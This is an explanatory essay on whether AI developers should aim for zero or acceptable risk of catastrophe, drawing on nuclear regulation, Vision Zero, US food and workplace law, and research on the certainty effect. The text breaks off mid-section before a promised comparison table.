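# Zero risk or acceptable risk in AI safety, and how the cost of removing small risks grows

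## What zero risk and acceptable risk mean

Acceptable risk is the amount of danger at which a person, company or society goes ahead with an activity instead of making it safer first or giving it up. Engineers and regulators have argued for decades about how much risk to accept from nuclear power stations, aircraft and medical devices. In AI safety, the same argument extends to harms as large as human extinction, and some people argue that the only acceptable risk of such harms is zero.

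Suppose a developer's staff estimate a 1% chance that releasing their new AI system would lead to a catastrophe. The company can release it now, spend a billion dollars on more safety work to lower the chance to 0.5%, or spend a second billion to reach 0.25%. The figures are invented, but this choice can illustrate most of the terms used in the subject.

The 1% is the *residual risk*, the probability of harm that remains after the safety measures taken so far. The company needs an *acceptable-risk threshold*, the highest residual risk at which it will release. With a threshold of 1%, it releases today. With a threshold of 0.5%, it spends the first billion and then releases. With a threshold of 0.1%, neither step on offer is enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a process in which an organisation sets its acceptability criteria during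 planning, before it identifies or measures any particular risk, and then reduces each risk until it meets them. The order matters because a company that sets its threshold after seeing the estimate can always choose 1% and release without reducing the risk.

The *marginal cost of risk reduction* is the cost of removing the next small unit of risk, here one percentage point. The first billion removes half a point, at a rate of $2 billion a point. The second removes a quarter of a point, at $4 billion a point, and a third halving at the same price would work out at $8 billion a point. The price per point doubles because each halving has less risk left to remove, not because the work gets harder. The Open University does the same calculation with tenfold cuts in its teaching material. The first cut removes 90% of the original risk and the second removes 9%, leaving 1%, which further cuts would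 shrink but never bring to zero.

The benefit of the company's spending depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. *Expected loss* is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected loss is 10,000 deaths at a 1% risk, 5,000 at 0.5% and 2,500 at 0.25%. The first billion dollars therefore prevents 5,000 expected deaths, at $200,000 each, and the second prevents 2,500, at $400,000 each.

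*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists four common meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. Here, "risk" with a percentage means the probability, and "expected loss" means the product.

Expected loss is hard to use when the harm has no obvious upper limit. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that an AI system is safe, even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would seem to carry infinite severity. The expected loss is then infinite whether the probability is 1% or 0.25%, so the company's two billion dollars did nothing to reduce it, and no threshold above zero could pass. Putting a very large finite number on the harm avoids the problem. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, the expected loss falls from 80 million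 deaths at 1% to 20 million at 0.25%, which is still appalling but allows the two options to be compared. So the demand for zero risk sometimes depends on how the harm is counted and has little to do with the probability.

### Three meanings of zero risk

"Zero risk" can mean a proof that harm is impossible, a target to work towards, or a rule against any activity that carries the risk. A good reply to one of these often doesn't address the others.

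Hardly anyone thinks ordinary activities can be proved free of risk. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), a guide for the general public from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator of workplace safety, says there is "no such thing as 'nil risk'". Lightning kills about one person in ten million each year. People ignore a chance that small, and HSE treats it as negligible, but it points out that a remote risk could still happen. For AI, *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that full alignment, meaning a complete match between a system's behaviour and human values, is impossible in theory as well as in practice. The paper is about robots that keep learning after release. No one has clear authority to choose the values for everybody, the values conflict and change over time, and engineers may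 fail to encode them in full detail. This is a good argument that such robots will sometimes do things people object to, but a weaker one that nobody could ever rule out a catastrophe, since a robot can be misaligned in many small ways and still lack the means to do great damage.

A target of zero risk sets a direction but not a point at which to release. A developer that cuts risk from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% is moving towards the target, but the target doesn't specify which level is low enough for release. Van Lier and colleagues make this complaint about the aim of maximising alignment, because a system can be very closely aligned and still learn behaviour that people find unacceptable. Engineers sometimes use a narrower goal that they can check. Ziosi and colleagues give the example that no single failure shall cause loss of life. A design can fully meet that goal and still cause a death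 when two parts fail together.

Under the zero-risk rule, the developer may not release at a risk of 1%, 0.25% or any other figure above zero, much as some food laws have banned any additive found to cause cancer. HSE's own tests include outright refusal when the risk is too great or the outcome too unacceptable. The fact that life is never free of risk doesn't refute such a rule, because the developer can comply by not releasing.

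The observation does show that compliance has drawbacks. HSE notes that people who stay at home still run the risk of a house fire, and would run other risks if they did something else. Van Lier and colleagues give the example of playground builders, who cannot guarantee that no child will ever fall, so they limit the heights, soften the ground and remove sharp edges. A rule against any chance of a broken arm would leave the children without a playground, and they would climb on something else. Whether the comparison applies to AI depends on how much worse than a broken arm the worst outcome could be.

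### Acceptable and tolerable

HSE distinguishes "acceptable" from "tolerable" risk, though the words are near synonyms in everyday speech. A risk is *acceptable* when people are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". A risk is *tolerable* when they will live with it for the sake of some benefit, trusting that somebody is controlling it properly and expecting it to be reduced further if and when it can be. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns sites where a major industrial accident could happen, divides risk into three regions: unacceptable at the top, broadly acceptable at the bottom, and between them a region where a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

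If the developer regards a 1% risk as acceptable, it goes ahead with the release and its safety team can move on to other work. If it regards the risk as merely tolerable, it still releases but has a duty to the public to reduce the risk further. Writers on AI do not always use the words this way. Van Lier and colleagues call misalignment acceptable when the residual risk is limited and justified and its assessment stays open to change, which is closer to what HSE means by tolerable.

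Tolerating a risk makes most sense when the risk is spread over time. A nuclear power station runs for decades, so an improvement in its tenth year protects people from then on. If most of the danger from an AI system comes in the first weeks after release, a promise to keep improving it is worth much less, because the public will have faced most of the danger before the improvements arrive.

A developer's acceptance of a risk threshold does not mean that the public accepts it. On HSE's figures, a person who climbs rocks solo for five hours every weekend runs a 1 in 100 risk of death per year, and high-risk groups of workers in industries such as mining run about 1 in 1,000. The climber chose that risk and enjoys the climbing, but most of the people whom an AI catastrophe would kill have no part in the decision to release the system. HSE observes that people want involuntary risks of this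 sort reduced to very low levels compared with the risks they choose to take. It concludes that the final judgement belongs to those who bear the risk, with experts advising them.

### One risk or many, terminal or recoverable

A 1% chance also means different things depending on how often someone takes it. Kasirzadeh illustrates expected loss with an AI model that gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations, where the average liability claim is $500,000. The expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. A hospital that runs 10,000 consultations can expect about 100 wrong answers and $50 million in claims, and the actual total will probably be close to that. It can insure itself, look for a pattern in the errors and correct the model. The hospital has *repeated exposure*, meaning that it takes the same kind of risk many times.

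The developer's release is a *single-shot decision*, a risk taken once with no chance to try again if it goes badly. Either nobody dies or a million people do. The expected loss of 10,000 deaths matches neither outcome, and the decision isn't repeated, so good and bad luck can't average out. Some people conclude that expected loss is the wrong guide to such a choice, while others think it is still the best one available.

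A risk threshold that looks strict for one model release can be loose for a series of releases. A team that ships one model considers only that release, while a regulator might consider ten models released over several years. If each of the ten carries an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

The other distinction is between recoverable and terminal harm. After *recoverable harm*, people can repair the damage, learn from it and continue. *Terminal harm* ends the series of exposures. Extinction is the clearest example, and Kasirzadeh's definition of existential risk also includes an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Harm counts as recoverable if the society taking the risk can recover, even if individual victims cannot. An air crash kills passengers, but investigators find the cause and the next aircraft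 is safer. Van Lier and colleagues consider recoverability more important than frequency. In their view, a low probability does not excuse irreversible harm, while people may tolerate frequent failures that they can repair.

The two distinctions are independent. A company that releases ten models, each with a small chance of causing extinction, faces repeated exposure to a terminal harm. It could not learn from an extinction, because no one would be left to study it.

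Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis gives a reason not to sort harms too quickly into recoverable and unrecoverable. Under this hypothesis, AI could cause an existential catastrophe through a long series of smaller, survivable disruptions that weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a modest shock causes a collapse. Each disruption could be correctly labelled recoverable even though their combined effect was not. She supports the hypothesis by analysing how these systems depend on one another, not with observed cases, so it is better read as a warning about such labels than as a forecast.

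### "How safe is safe enough?"

People were asking how much risk to accept before anyone outside a small circle of scientists worried about advanced AI. In the summer of 1968, the journal *Law and Contemporary Problems* ran a symposium on safety. Its *Foreword* (1968) gave the common theme as "How much safety is enough?" and applied the question to lawmakers and regulators, and also to a person wondering whether to take up skydiving.

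A year later, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer it with numbers from the historical record. If people go on driving, flying and mining at certain death rates, those rates indicate what risks society will accept in return for the benefits. Economists call this the method of revealed preferences. Starr assumed that national accident records show consistent patterns, and that the preferences behind them last long enough to guide future decisions. He tentatively concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, that the death rate from disease serves as a psychological yardstick for other risks, and that acceptable risk rises with about the third power of the benefit, so a technology twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous.

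*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) reanalysed Starr's data and found that his numbers did not hold up well. Starr had compared miners' wages with their accident rates. When Otway and Cohen subtracted the part of the wage that pays for ordinary labour, his third-power curve became nearly a straight line. For voluntary activities they found a power of 1.8, and for involuntary ones roughly the sixth power, from only three usable data points. The two fitted curves crossed, which made the factor of 1,000 look speculative. Otway and Cohen agreed that personal control over a risk seems to matter a great deal to people, but rejected any simple formula for how much. They also noted that Starr had hedged his results more carefully than many who cited him.

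The method has a more basic limit. Starr wrote that societies reached their balance of benefit and risk "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". Trial and error works for cars and coal mines, where people are exposed to the risk repeatedly and society can recover from the harm, but there can be no historical record of how much extinction risk people learned to accept.

Work on the question continued in nuclear regulation. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) was a critical guide written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1984), a book by the same five authors, opens with a chapter titled "How safe is safe enough?" It compares three ways of answering: leave it to professional judgement, infer it from the risks society already lives with (called bootstrapping, as in Starr's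 method), or work it out by formal analysis of costs and benefits. In Britain, Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the proposed Sizewell B nuclear station recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and HSE responded with its 1988 document.

Writers on AI have adopted much of this framework. Ziosi and colleagues organise their review around the stages in international risk-management standards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* uses the idea of a "risk owner", who may decide to deploy a system when the effort of reducing a risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Economists have also contributed, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models which way of lowering the probability of catastrophe has the lower marginal cost.

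But most probabilities in the AI debate are far from 1%. That economic model starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, which it treats as the upper end of a range, and also tests 25%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, estimates more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Franzen himself worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill each other. These figures are personal judgements and model inputs, not measured frequencies, and they differ by far more than the gap between 1% and 0.25%. If the higher estimates are roughly right, tens of percentage points of risk would have to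 be removed before the rising cost of removing the last fraction of a percent became the main difficulty.

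## Deciding whether zero can be the target

A developer facing a 1% chance of catastrophe could treat zero risk as a target to work toward or as a rule against releasing the system while any risk remains. Many of the same arguments support both, but the developer would give up far more by following the rule, so the rule needs stronger arguments.

### Consent and creep

The moral case for zero is that nobody may expose another person to a risk of death without that person's consent, however small the risk and however large the benefit to others. A surgeon whose operation kills 1% of patients needs the patient's consent, even if the operation would help someone else. By the same reasoning, the developer may not put a million people at risk of death by releasing its system without their consent, even if the release benefits its customers.

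Taken literally, this principle forbids nearly everything. Every driver puts pedestrians at some small risk of death without asking them, and so does anyone who lights a gas stove in a block of flats. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right gives way when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians lose some safety to drivers, and in return they get ambulances, deliveries and the chance to drive.

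An AI release fits Hansson's condition less well. The company's owners and customers would get much of the benefit, while someone who never uses the system would face the same chance of dying in the catastrophe. That person might still gain from medicines the system helps to discover, so a release could meet the condition, but the company is a poor judge of whether it does. The company also can't get consent from all eight billion people. If a single refusal can stop a release, no technology with worldwide effects could be approved, and if a majority can approve one, the minority still bears a risk it refused. The consent argument is therefore workable only as a requirement for a legitimate collective decision and a fair share of the benefits. That requirement is hard to meet, but it doesn't rule out a target above zero, because people could legitimately decide to accept a 0.1% risk.

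A more practical argument for a target of zero is that once people tolerate some risk, the level they tolerate tends to rise. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this pattern in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 and killed seven astronauts. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for this damage, but engineers and managers judged it acceptable. When the shuttle returned safely, they used the new level of damage as the baseline for their next decision. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Under a limit of zero, any damage to the seals is a breach, so nobody has to argue about whether it is slightly worse than on the last flight.

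People can also drift from a target of zero by hiding incidents they should count. Sidney Dekker, who studies workplace safety, warns that in companies with zero-injury goals, workers may conceal injuries for fear of blame, and managers may leave incidents out of their reports to protect their bonuses. An AI company that punished its staff for every reported incident would probably get fewer reports and learn less about its systems.

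### Sweden's Vision Zero

The best-known public policy with a target of zero is Vision Zero, which the Swedish parliament adopted unanimously in 1997. Its long-term goal is that no one dies or is seriously injured in road traffic. Swedish planners had previously relied on cost-benefit analysis and on persuading road users to behave better, because investigators blamed road users for about 95% of crashes. Vision Zero's creators assumed that people would keep making mistakes, and gave the main responsibility for safety to those who design roads and vehicles.

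Vision Zero, the road safety policy, aims for zero deaths and serious injuries, not zero crashes. When engineers replace the traffic lights at a crossroads with a roundabout, drivers tend to have more collisions, but at lower speeds, and far fewer people die. A planner aiming for zero crashes might keep the lights. An AI developer could similarly choose to aim for zero catastrophes while accepting many small failures.

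Supporters also credit the target with driving invention. *Mission-oriented innovation policy*, by Craens, Frenken and Meelen, groups Vision Zero with NASA's mission to the Moon as a policy in which a concrete goal directs the efforts of many parties. Seat-belt reminders are a good example. In a study of about 3,000 Swedish drivers, 82.3% wore a belt in cars without a reminder and 98.9% in cars with one. By 2017, 97% of Sweden's public buses had alcohol interlocks, which stop a driver who has been drinking from starting the engine. But American carmakers were fitting belt reminders in the 1970s, so Vision Zero probably did more to spread such devices than to prompt their invention.

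Road deaths in Sweden fell from 541 in 1997 to 223 in 2019, a drop of 59%. Progress was slow at first, and 471 people died in 2007, when the government's interim target allowed 270. Over the same 22 years, deaths in Great Britain fell by about half, from roughly 3,600 to 1,750. Its national target from 2000 was a 40% cut in deaths and serious injuries by 2010. Studies of Norwegian counties and of 14 countries found that places with ambitious numerical targets did better than places with vague targets or none, but they did not compare a zero target with a demanding target above zero. The Swedish record shows that a country can make large gains under a zero target, but it is much weaker evidence that choosing zero caused those gains.

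Trafikverket, the Swedish transport administration, acknowledges in *How dreams can become reality* that critics called Vision Zero impossible from the start. When researchers interviewed 20 Swedish municipal politicians responsible for road safety, most thought Vision Zero was important but unrealistic. Some saw no point in a vision that nobody could achieve, while others still thought it was the only morally acceptable goal.

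It can be rational to pursue a goal that nobody can reach, as long as people can tell whether they are getting closer and haven't given up on it. The usual objection, set out in *Utopian Goals* (Edvardsson Björnberg, 2008), is that such a goal doesn't help people choose what to do. Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007), in *Vision Zero*, reply that people need only be able to get closer to a goal, not to reach it. Political movements have pursued justice and freedom in this way for centuries. Vision Zero also gives planners a direction and an end point, though it lacks a date, which interim targets can supply. Psychologists have found that people generally put more effort into harder goals, until the gap looks so large that they give up.

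AI developers would have trouble meeting the first of those conditions. The Swedish authorities count deaths every year and could see in 2007 that they were behind. A developer that believes it has cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.5% has no such count to check that belief against. It has to rely on indirect evidence and could spend years moving in the wrong direction without noticing.

Sweden also kept its roads open in 1997, which it could not have done if safety came before everything else. Defenders of Vision Zero accept compromises with cost and mobility but regard each one as temporary and unsatisfactory. They compare Vision Zero to law enforcement, where police forces have limited budgets but none aims for an economically optimal number of manslaughters. In practice, a risk accepted on these terms is close to what HSE calls a tolerable risk.

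### What supporters of a superintelligence ban ask for

People who want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, can sound as if they want zero risk. Their best-known text is a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in October 2025. Its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* sets two conditions for lifting the ban: scientists must broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support the project.

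Neither condition requires zero risk. Scientists broadly agree that airliners are safe, even though airliners occasionally crash. The condition about public support is a collective version of the consent argument, and a public that understood a small risk could vote to accept it. The statement can fairly be criticized for containing no number. Opponents of superintelligence could keep saying that the consensus isn't broad enough, which would make a ban that was meant to be conditional permanent in practice.

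The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, says in *The Problem* (2024) that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. MIRI also quotes Hinton, who has called a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years a reasonable number to give governments, but said in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%.

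Someone who believes these figures can oppose superintelligence without a zero-risk principle. A 10% risk is ten times too high for a developer with a threshold of 1%, and a hundred times too high if the threshold is 0.1%. Telling MIRI's staff that nothing in life is free of risk therefore doesn't answer their argument. A better reply would give evidence that the risk is much lower than they think, or that a ban would be worse. The zero-risk principle would matter for someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a million and still wanted a permanent ban, but neither document's argument depends on that position.

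### The case against zero

The simplest objection to a target of zero is that a developer could never show that it had reached it. A system can behave well in every test and in all its use so far, and still fail in circumstances nobody thought to test. Even if the true risk were zero, a rule that required proof would keep the system off the market forever. This objection is decisive against a demand for proof, but it has less force against a ban on a particular activity, because a government can more easily check whether a company is doing something forbidden than whether that activity is harmless.

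Another objection is that the money a company spends removing the last and most expensive traces of one risk can't go toward reducing others. Suppose a billion dollars could cut the chance of one catastrophe from 0.1% to zero or the chance of another from 3% to 2%, and that either catastrophe would kill a million people. The first option prevents 1,000 expected deaths and the second prevents 10,000. A developer who insists on eliminating the first risk therefore accepts 9,000 more expected deaths.

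The Norwegian economist Rune Elvik made a bolder version of this argument against Vision Zero in 1999. He suggested that eliminating traffic deaths could take so much money from fighting other causes of death that overall mortality would rise. Part of his reasoning was that poorer people die younger, so expensive regulations kill people by making a country poorer. That step is shaky because money spent on safer roads is income for the people who build them, and nobody knows how many deaths, if any, follow from a given loss of national income. The simple comparison between two hazards avoids this problem, but it assumes that money saved on one hazard would go to the other, when a company that saves a billion dollars on safety may well spend it on a larger model.

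The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that forbidding an activity has risks of its own. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he attacks the strong form of the precautionary principle, which bars people from an activity until they have shown that it is safe. He argues that the principle, if applied consistently, would forbid every option, including caution. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal, and the smoke kills people. A regulator who holds back a new drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. Sunstein thinks people find the principle useful only because they notice the vivid risks and overlook the others. Applied to AI, the objection is that a ban would also lose the lives that a safe system could have saved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that going without superintelligence is itself deadly.

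But having risks on both sides doesn't make them equal. If a medicine is delayed, people die who could have lived, but it can still save those who fall ill later, whereas extinction leaves nobody to save. Sunstein accepts much of this. He defends a narrower principle for catastrophes, which allows people to guard against the worst case when they can't assign probabilities to it, provided that the precautions aren't too burdensome and don't create comparable dangers. His objection shows that "this might be dangerous" isn't a sufficient argument, because people still have to compare the danger of acting with the danger of refraining.

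### Two American legal tests

The United States tried a zero-risk rule in 1958, when Congress added the Delaney Clause to the law on food additives. The clause barred the approval of any additive found "to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Congress added a similar clause for colourings in 1960. Neither clause let regulators consider how large the risk was or what people would lose by giving up the substance.

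The rule was easier to apply in 1958, when chemists could detect only fairly large traces and had tested few substances on animals. As the instruments and tests improved, regulators found more carcinogens, and in smaller amounts. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved to ban the sweetener saccharin after rats fed very large doses developed bladder cancer. Diabetics and dieters protested, and Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the process by which saccharin causes cancer in rats doesn't occur in people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

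In the 1980s the FDA tried to exempt trivial risks from the Delaney Clause. It approved two cosmetic dyes whose lifetime cancer risks it estimated at no more than 1 in 9 million and 1 in 19 billion. At the lower rate, less than one cancer would be expected if everyone now alive used the dye for life. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that Congress had written the clause to rule out such an exception. The same year, a National Research Council committee pointed out that the rules could force regulators to refuse a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers went on using older, more dangerous ones. Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause in 1996 and substituted a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm. The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA cited it in withdrawing approval for the food dye Red No. 3, although the agency said that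 the way the dye causes cancer in male rats does not occur in humans.

Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA presumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless proven otherwise, so it set the limit as low as industry could manage without being ruined. It did not establish how many workers, if any, were getting leukaemia at 10 parts per million.

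In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on workers' exposure to benzene. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since driving a car and breathing city air carry some risk but few people call them unsafe. Before tightening the limit, OSHA had to show that the existing one left workers with a significant risk. Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. He left OSHA to judge the risks in between, and allowed it to be cautious where the science was uncertain.

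An industry witness in the case had estimated that exposure at existing levels would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that annual risk of 1 in 90,000 adds up to at most 15 deaths among the 30,000, or 1 in 2,000. This is within a factor of two of the upper marker, the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. In 1987 OSHA again set the limit at 1 part per million, this time with an assessment of the risk. The demand for evidence had delayed the stricter limit by about nine years.

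Only four U.S. Supreme Court justices endorsed that reading of "safe". A fifth, William Rehnquist, voted against OSHA because he thought Congress had given it too little guidance, and the other four dissented. The ruling also left open whether OSHA had to weigh costs against benefits once it had found a significant risk. The Court decided in a 1981 case about cotton dust that OSHA did not have to.

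The courts in the benzene and dye cases left the choice of zero risk to Congress. In the benzene case, Stevens said that OSHA's approach would have been proper if Congress had meant to eliminate every risk of serious harm. The appeals court in the dye case enforced zero because it found that Congress had meant to require it. The history of the Delaney Clause is better evidence about whether a zero rule works. Congress backed away from the clause twice, once when the public wanted the product at issue and once when the rule was protecting worse products.

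### Paying extra for certainty

Some of the appeal of zero may come from the certainty effect, the name Kahneman and Tversky (1979) gave in *Prospect Theory* to people's tendency to give extra weight to outcomes they consider certain compared with those that are merely probable. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the sure sum. They then divided both probabilities by four, offering a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% chose the larger prize. On the standard theory of rational choice, dividing both probabilities by the same number should not change anyone's preference, but here it also removed the certainty of the smaller prize.

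Kahneman and Tversky also discussed a question about Russian roulette, which they credited to the economist Richard Zeckhauser. You are forced to play with a six-chamber revolver but can pay to remove one bullet. Would you pay more to go from four bullets to three, or from one to none? Either choice lowers the chance of death by the same amount, one sixth, but they thought most people would pay much more to remove the last bullet.

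Standard theory gives the opposite answer if money is useless to the dead, so a player should pay more to remove one of four bullets than to remove the only bullet. Take a player with $300,000 who values each dollar equally and cares only about money he lives to spend. Removing one of four bullets raises his chance of survival from 2/6 to 3/6. The most he should pay is the price *x* at which 3/6 × (300,000 − *x*) equals 2/6 × 300,000, which is $100,000. Removing the only bullet raises his chance from 5/6 to 1, and the same calculation gives a maximum of $50,000. The more likely he is to die anyway, the less he loses by spending the money. This reasoning applies less to a player who wants to leave money to his children.

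Viscusi, Magat and Huber looked for a similar pattern in shopping in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks* (1987). Interviewers recruited more than 1,500 people at a shopping mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina, and showed each a realistic but fictitious insecticide or toilet cleaner. The insecticide cost $10 a bottle and caused two kinds of injury, each at a rate of 15 per 10,000 bottles. The interviewers asked how much more people would pay for safer versions. The table gives the average value people placed on each reduction in the insecticide's risk.

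| Cut in each of the two injuries, per 10,000 bottles | Households without young children | Households with young children |
|---|---|---|
| From 15 to 10 | $1.04 | $1.84 |
| From 10 to 5 | $0.34 | $0.54 |
| From 5 to 0 | $2.41 | $5.71 |

The drop between the first two steps is what economists would predict, since people who have already bought some safety have less money and less risk left. But people without young children valued the last step at seven times the one before it, when the same logic predicts a further drop. Most people in every group valued the last step more than the one before it, and at most 11% valued it less. The answers were hypothetical, and Viscusi and colleagues cautioned that they had designed the study to test theories, not to estimate what the whole population would pay.

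In *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993) mailed a questionnaire to people with influence over public money: legislators, judges, oil and chemical executives, environmentalists, economists and experts on waste policy. One question posed a similar choice. In it, landfill leakage causes eight cancers a year in a city of two million and four in a city of one million. Respondents ranked three clean-up plans, one of which removed all the risk in the smaller city. In one version, every plan prevented six cancers a year. In the other, the plan that reached zero in the smaller city prevented five, and the other two still prevented six.

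When the plans were equal, 18% of respondents ranked the zero plan first. Baron and colleagues counted this as zero-risk bias, but the evidence is weak because people choosing at random would have put that plan first a third of the time. The other version gives stronger evidence. In it, the zero plan prevented the fewest cancers, yet 42% of respondents did not rank it last, and 11% ranked it first. Legislators, judges and environmentalists favoured the zero plan most often, and economists and waste experts least. Return rates were low, from 9% of legislators to 45% of judges, so the percentages may not hold for those groups as a whole. Baron and colleagues suggest that this preference may help to explain why Superfund, the American toxic waste clean-up programme, required complete clean-up at some sites when partial work at more sites would have done more good.

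Paying extra for zero isn't always a mistake, though. Parents with a slightly poisonous insecticide in the shed have to lock the shed whether the risk is 10 in 10,000 or 5 in 10,000, but with a harmless product they can stop. Viscusi and colleagues accept that relief from anxiety, and from the trouble of thinking about a risk, can justify a premium. But they also suggest that people may overestimate small risks, and so overestimate what they gain by removing them. The same shoppers also reacted very strongly to small increases. When the interviewers offered a discount on a product with one more injury of each kind per 10,000 bottles, between 62% and 77% refused it at any price. Convenience can't explain those refusals, because parents already have to lock the shed when the risk is 15 in 10,000, before it rises to 16.

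Peace of mind might even justify the landfill plan that prevented one fewer cancer. If society would pay $10 million to prevent a cancer (an invented figure), the extra case costs the equivalent of $10 a year for each of the million people in the smaller city. Many of them would pay that to stop worrying about their water. But the extra cancer would occur in the larger city, whose residents get no such relief.

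Smallpox is a clear case in which eliminating the last cases was worth more than the earlier reductions. While the disease survived anywhere, governments had to keep up some mix of vaccination, border checks and surveillance, and the vaccine itself killed about one in a million first-time recipients. After the last natural case in 1977, the world could stop vaccinating, which it could not have done with even a hundred cases left.

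That benefit depends on the risk actually being zero and on people knowing that it is. A company that deletes every copy of an AI model can stop monitoring it, but a company that concludes from tests that a model is harmless should keep monitoring it, because the tests may have missed something. The second company saves nothing on monitoring, so it has no reason to pay extra to remove the last fraction of a percent of risk.

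### A test for a particular hazard

Anyone deciding whether to aim for zero risk can ask whether a design or a way of abstaining would remove the hazard entirely, and what risk would take its place.

The manufacturer can easily replace the cosmetic dye with another colour and need only check that the substitute isn't riskier. Zero is affordable there, even though the benefit is close to nothing. Benzene would have been harder to eliminate. In 1976 American industry produced about 11 billion pounds of it, and motor fuel contained up to 2%. Even OSHA never proposed to eliminate it.

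The second question matters more when an AI system takes over work that people already do badly. A hospital can eliminate the risk that an AI model prescribes a fatal dose by not letting the model prescribe. Doctors will then write all the prescriptions. If the rate of dangerous errors is 2 per 10,000 cases for doctors and 1 per 10,000 for the model, the doctors will make twice as many dangerous errors as the model would have made.

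No design for superintelligence is known to remove the risk of extinction, so the only way to eliminate that risk is for everyone to refrain from building it. A company that stops removes the risk from its own systems, but its competitors may continue. An enforced worldwide ban could remove nearly all of the hazard while it lasted, but it would create risks of secret projects, conflict over enforcement, and deaths from diseases that a safe system might have cured. If Hinton's 10% estimate is about right, those risks would have to be enormous to outweigh the ban's benefits. But if the true figure is nearer one in a million, a single war over enforcement could kill more people than the ban would be expected to save among those now alive.

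## Estimating what the next reduction in risk will cost

The developer in the opening example pays a billion dollars to halve its risk from 1% to 0.5%, and assumes that another billion will halve it again. The second halving could cost ten billion dollars, or a better design could make it nearly free. Most such cost forecasts follow one of two simple curves, which can give very different estimates.

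### Two cost curves

Suppose a developer faces a 16% risk and can halve it for $100 million, however often it has done so already. After it has spent *x*, the residual risk is

*r* = *r*₀ · e^(−*kx*)

Here *r*₀ is the risk before the spending, e is a constant (about 2.718), and *k* measures how quickly risk falls as spending rises. The curve is exponential, so each halving of the risk costs the same amount, 0.693/*k*, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. If each halving costs $100 million, *k* is about 0.0069 per million dollars.

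The formula also gives the marginal cost. One more dollar lowers the risk by *k* × *r*, so removing a small amount of risk costs 1/(*kr*) dollars per unit. This is why the price per point doubled with each halving in the opening example. Going from 16% to 8% removes eight percentage points for $100 million, or $12.5 million a point. Going from 2% to 1% costs $100 million a point, and going from 0.2% to 0.1% costs $1 billion a point.

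Those prices per point can mislead, because the later steps are so small. The developer spends $400 million to reduce the risk from 16% to 1%, and another $332 million to reduce it to 0.1%. Total spending less than doubles in that last stretch, even though the price per point has risen eightyfold since the start.

On the other curve, a power law, the total bill grows much faster:

*r* = *r*₀ · (*x*₀/*x*)^*a*

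Now *x* is everything the developer has spent so far, *x*₀ is what it had spent when the risk was *r*₀, and *a* measures how effectively spending reduces risk. Each halving of the risk multiplies total spending by 2^(1/*a*). If *a* is 1, the total doubles each time, and the marginal cost grows as 1/*r*² instead of 1/*r*. The table compares the two curves for a developer that has already spent $100 million and reduced the risk to 16%.

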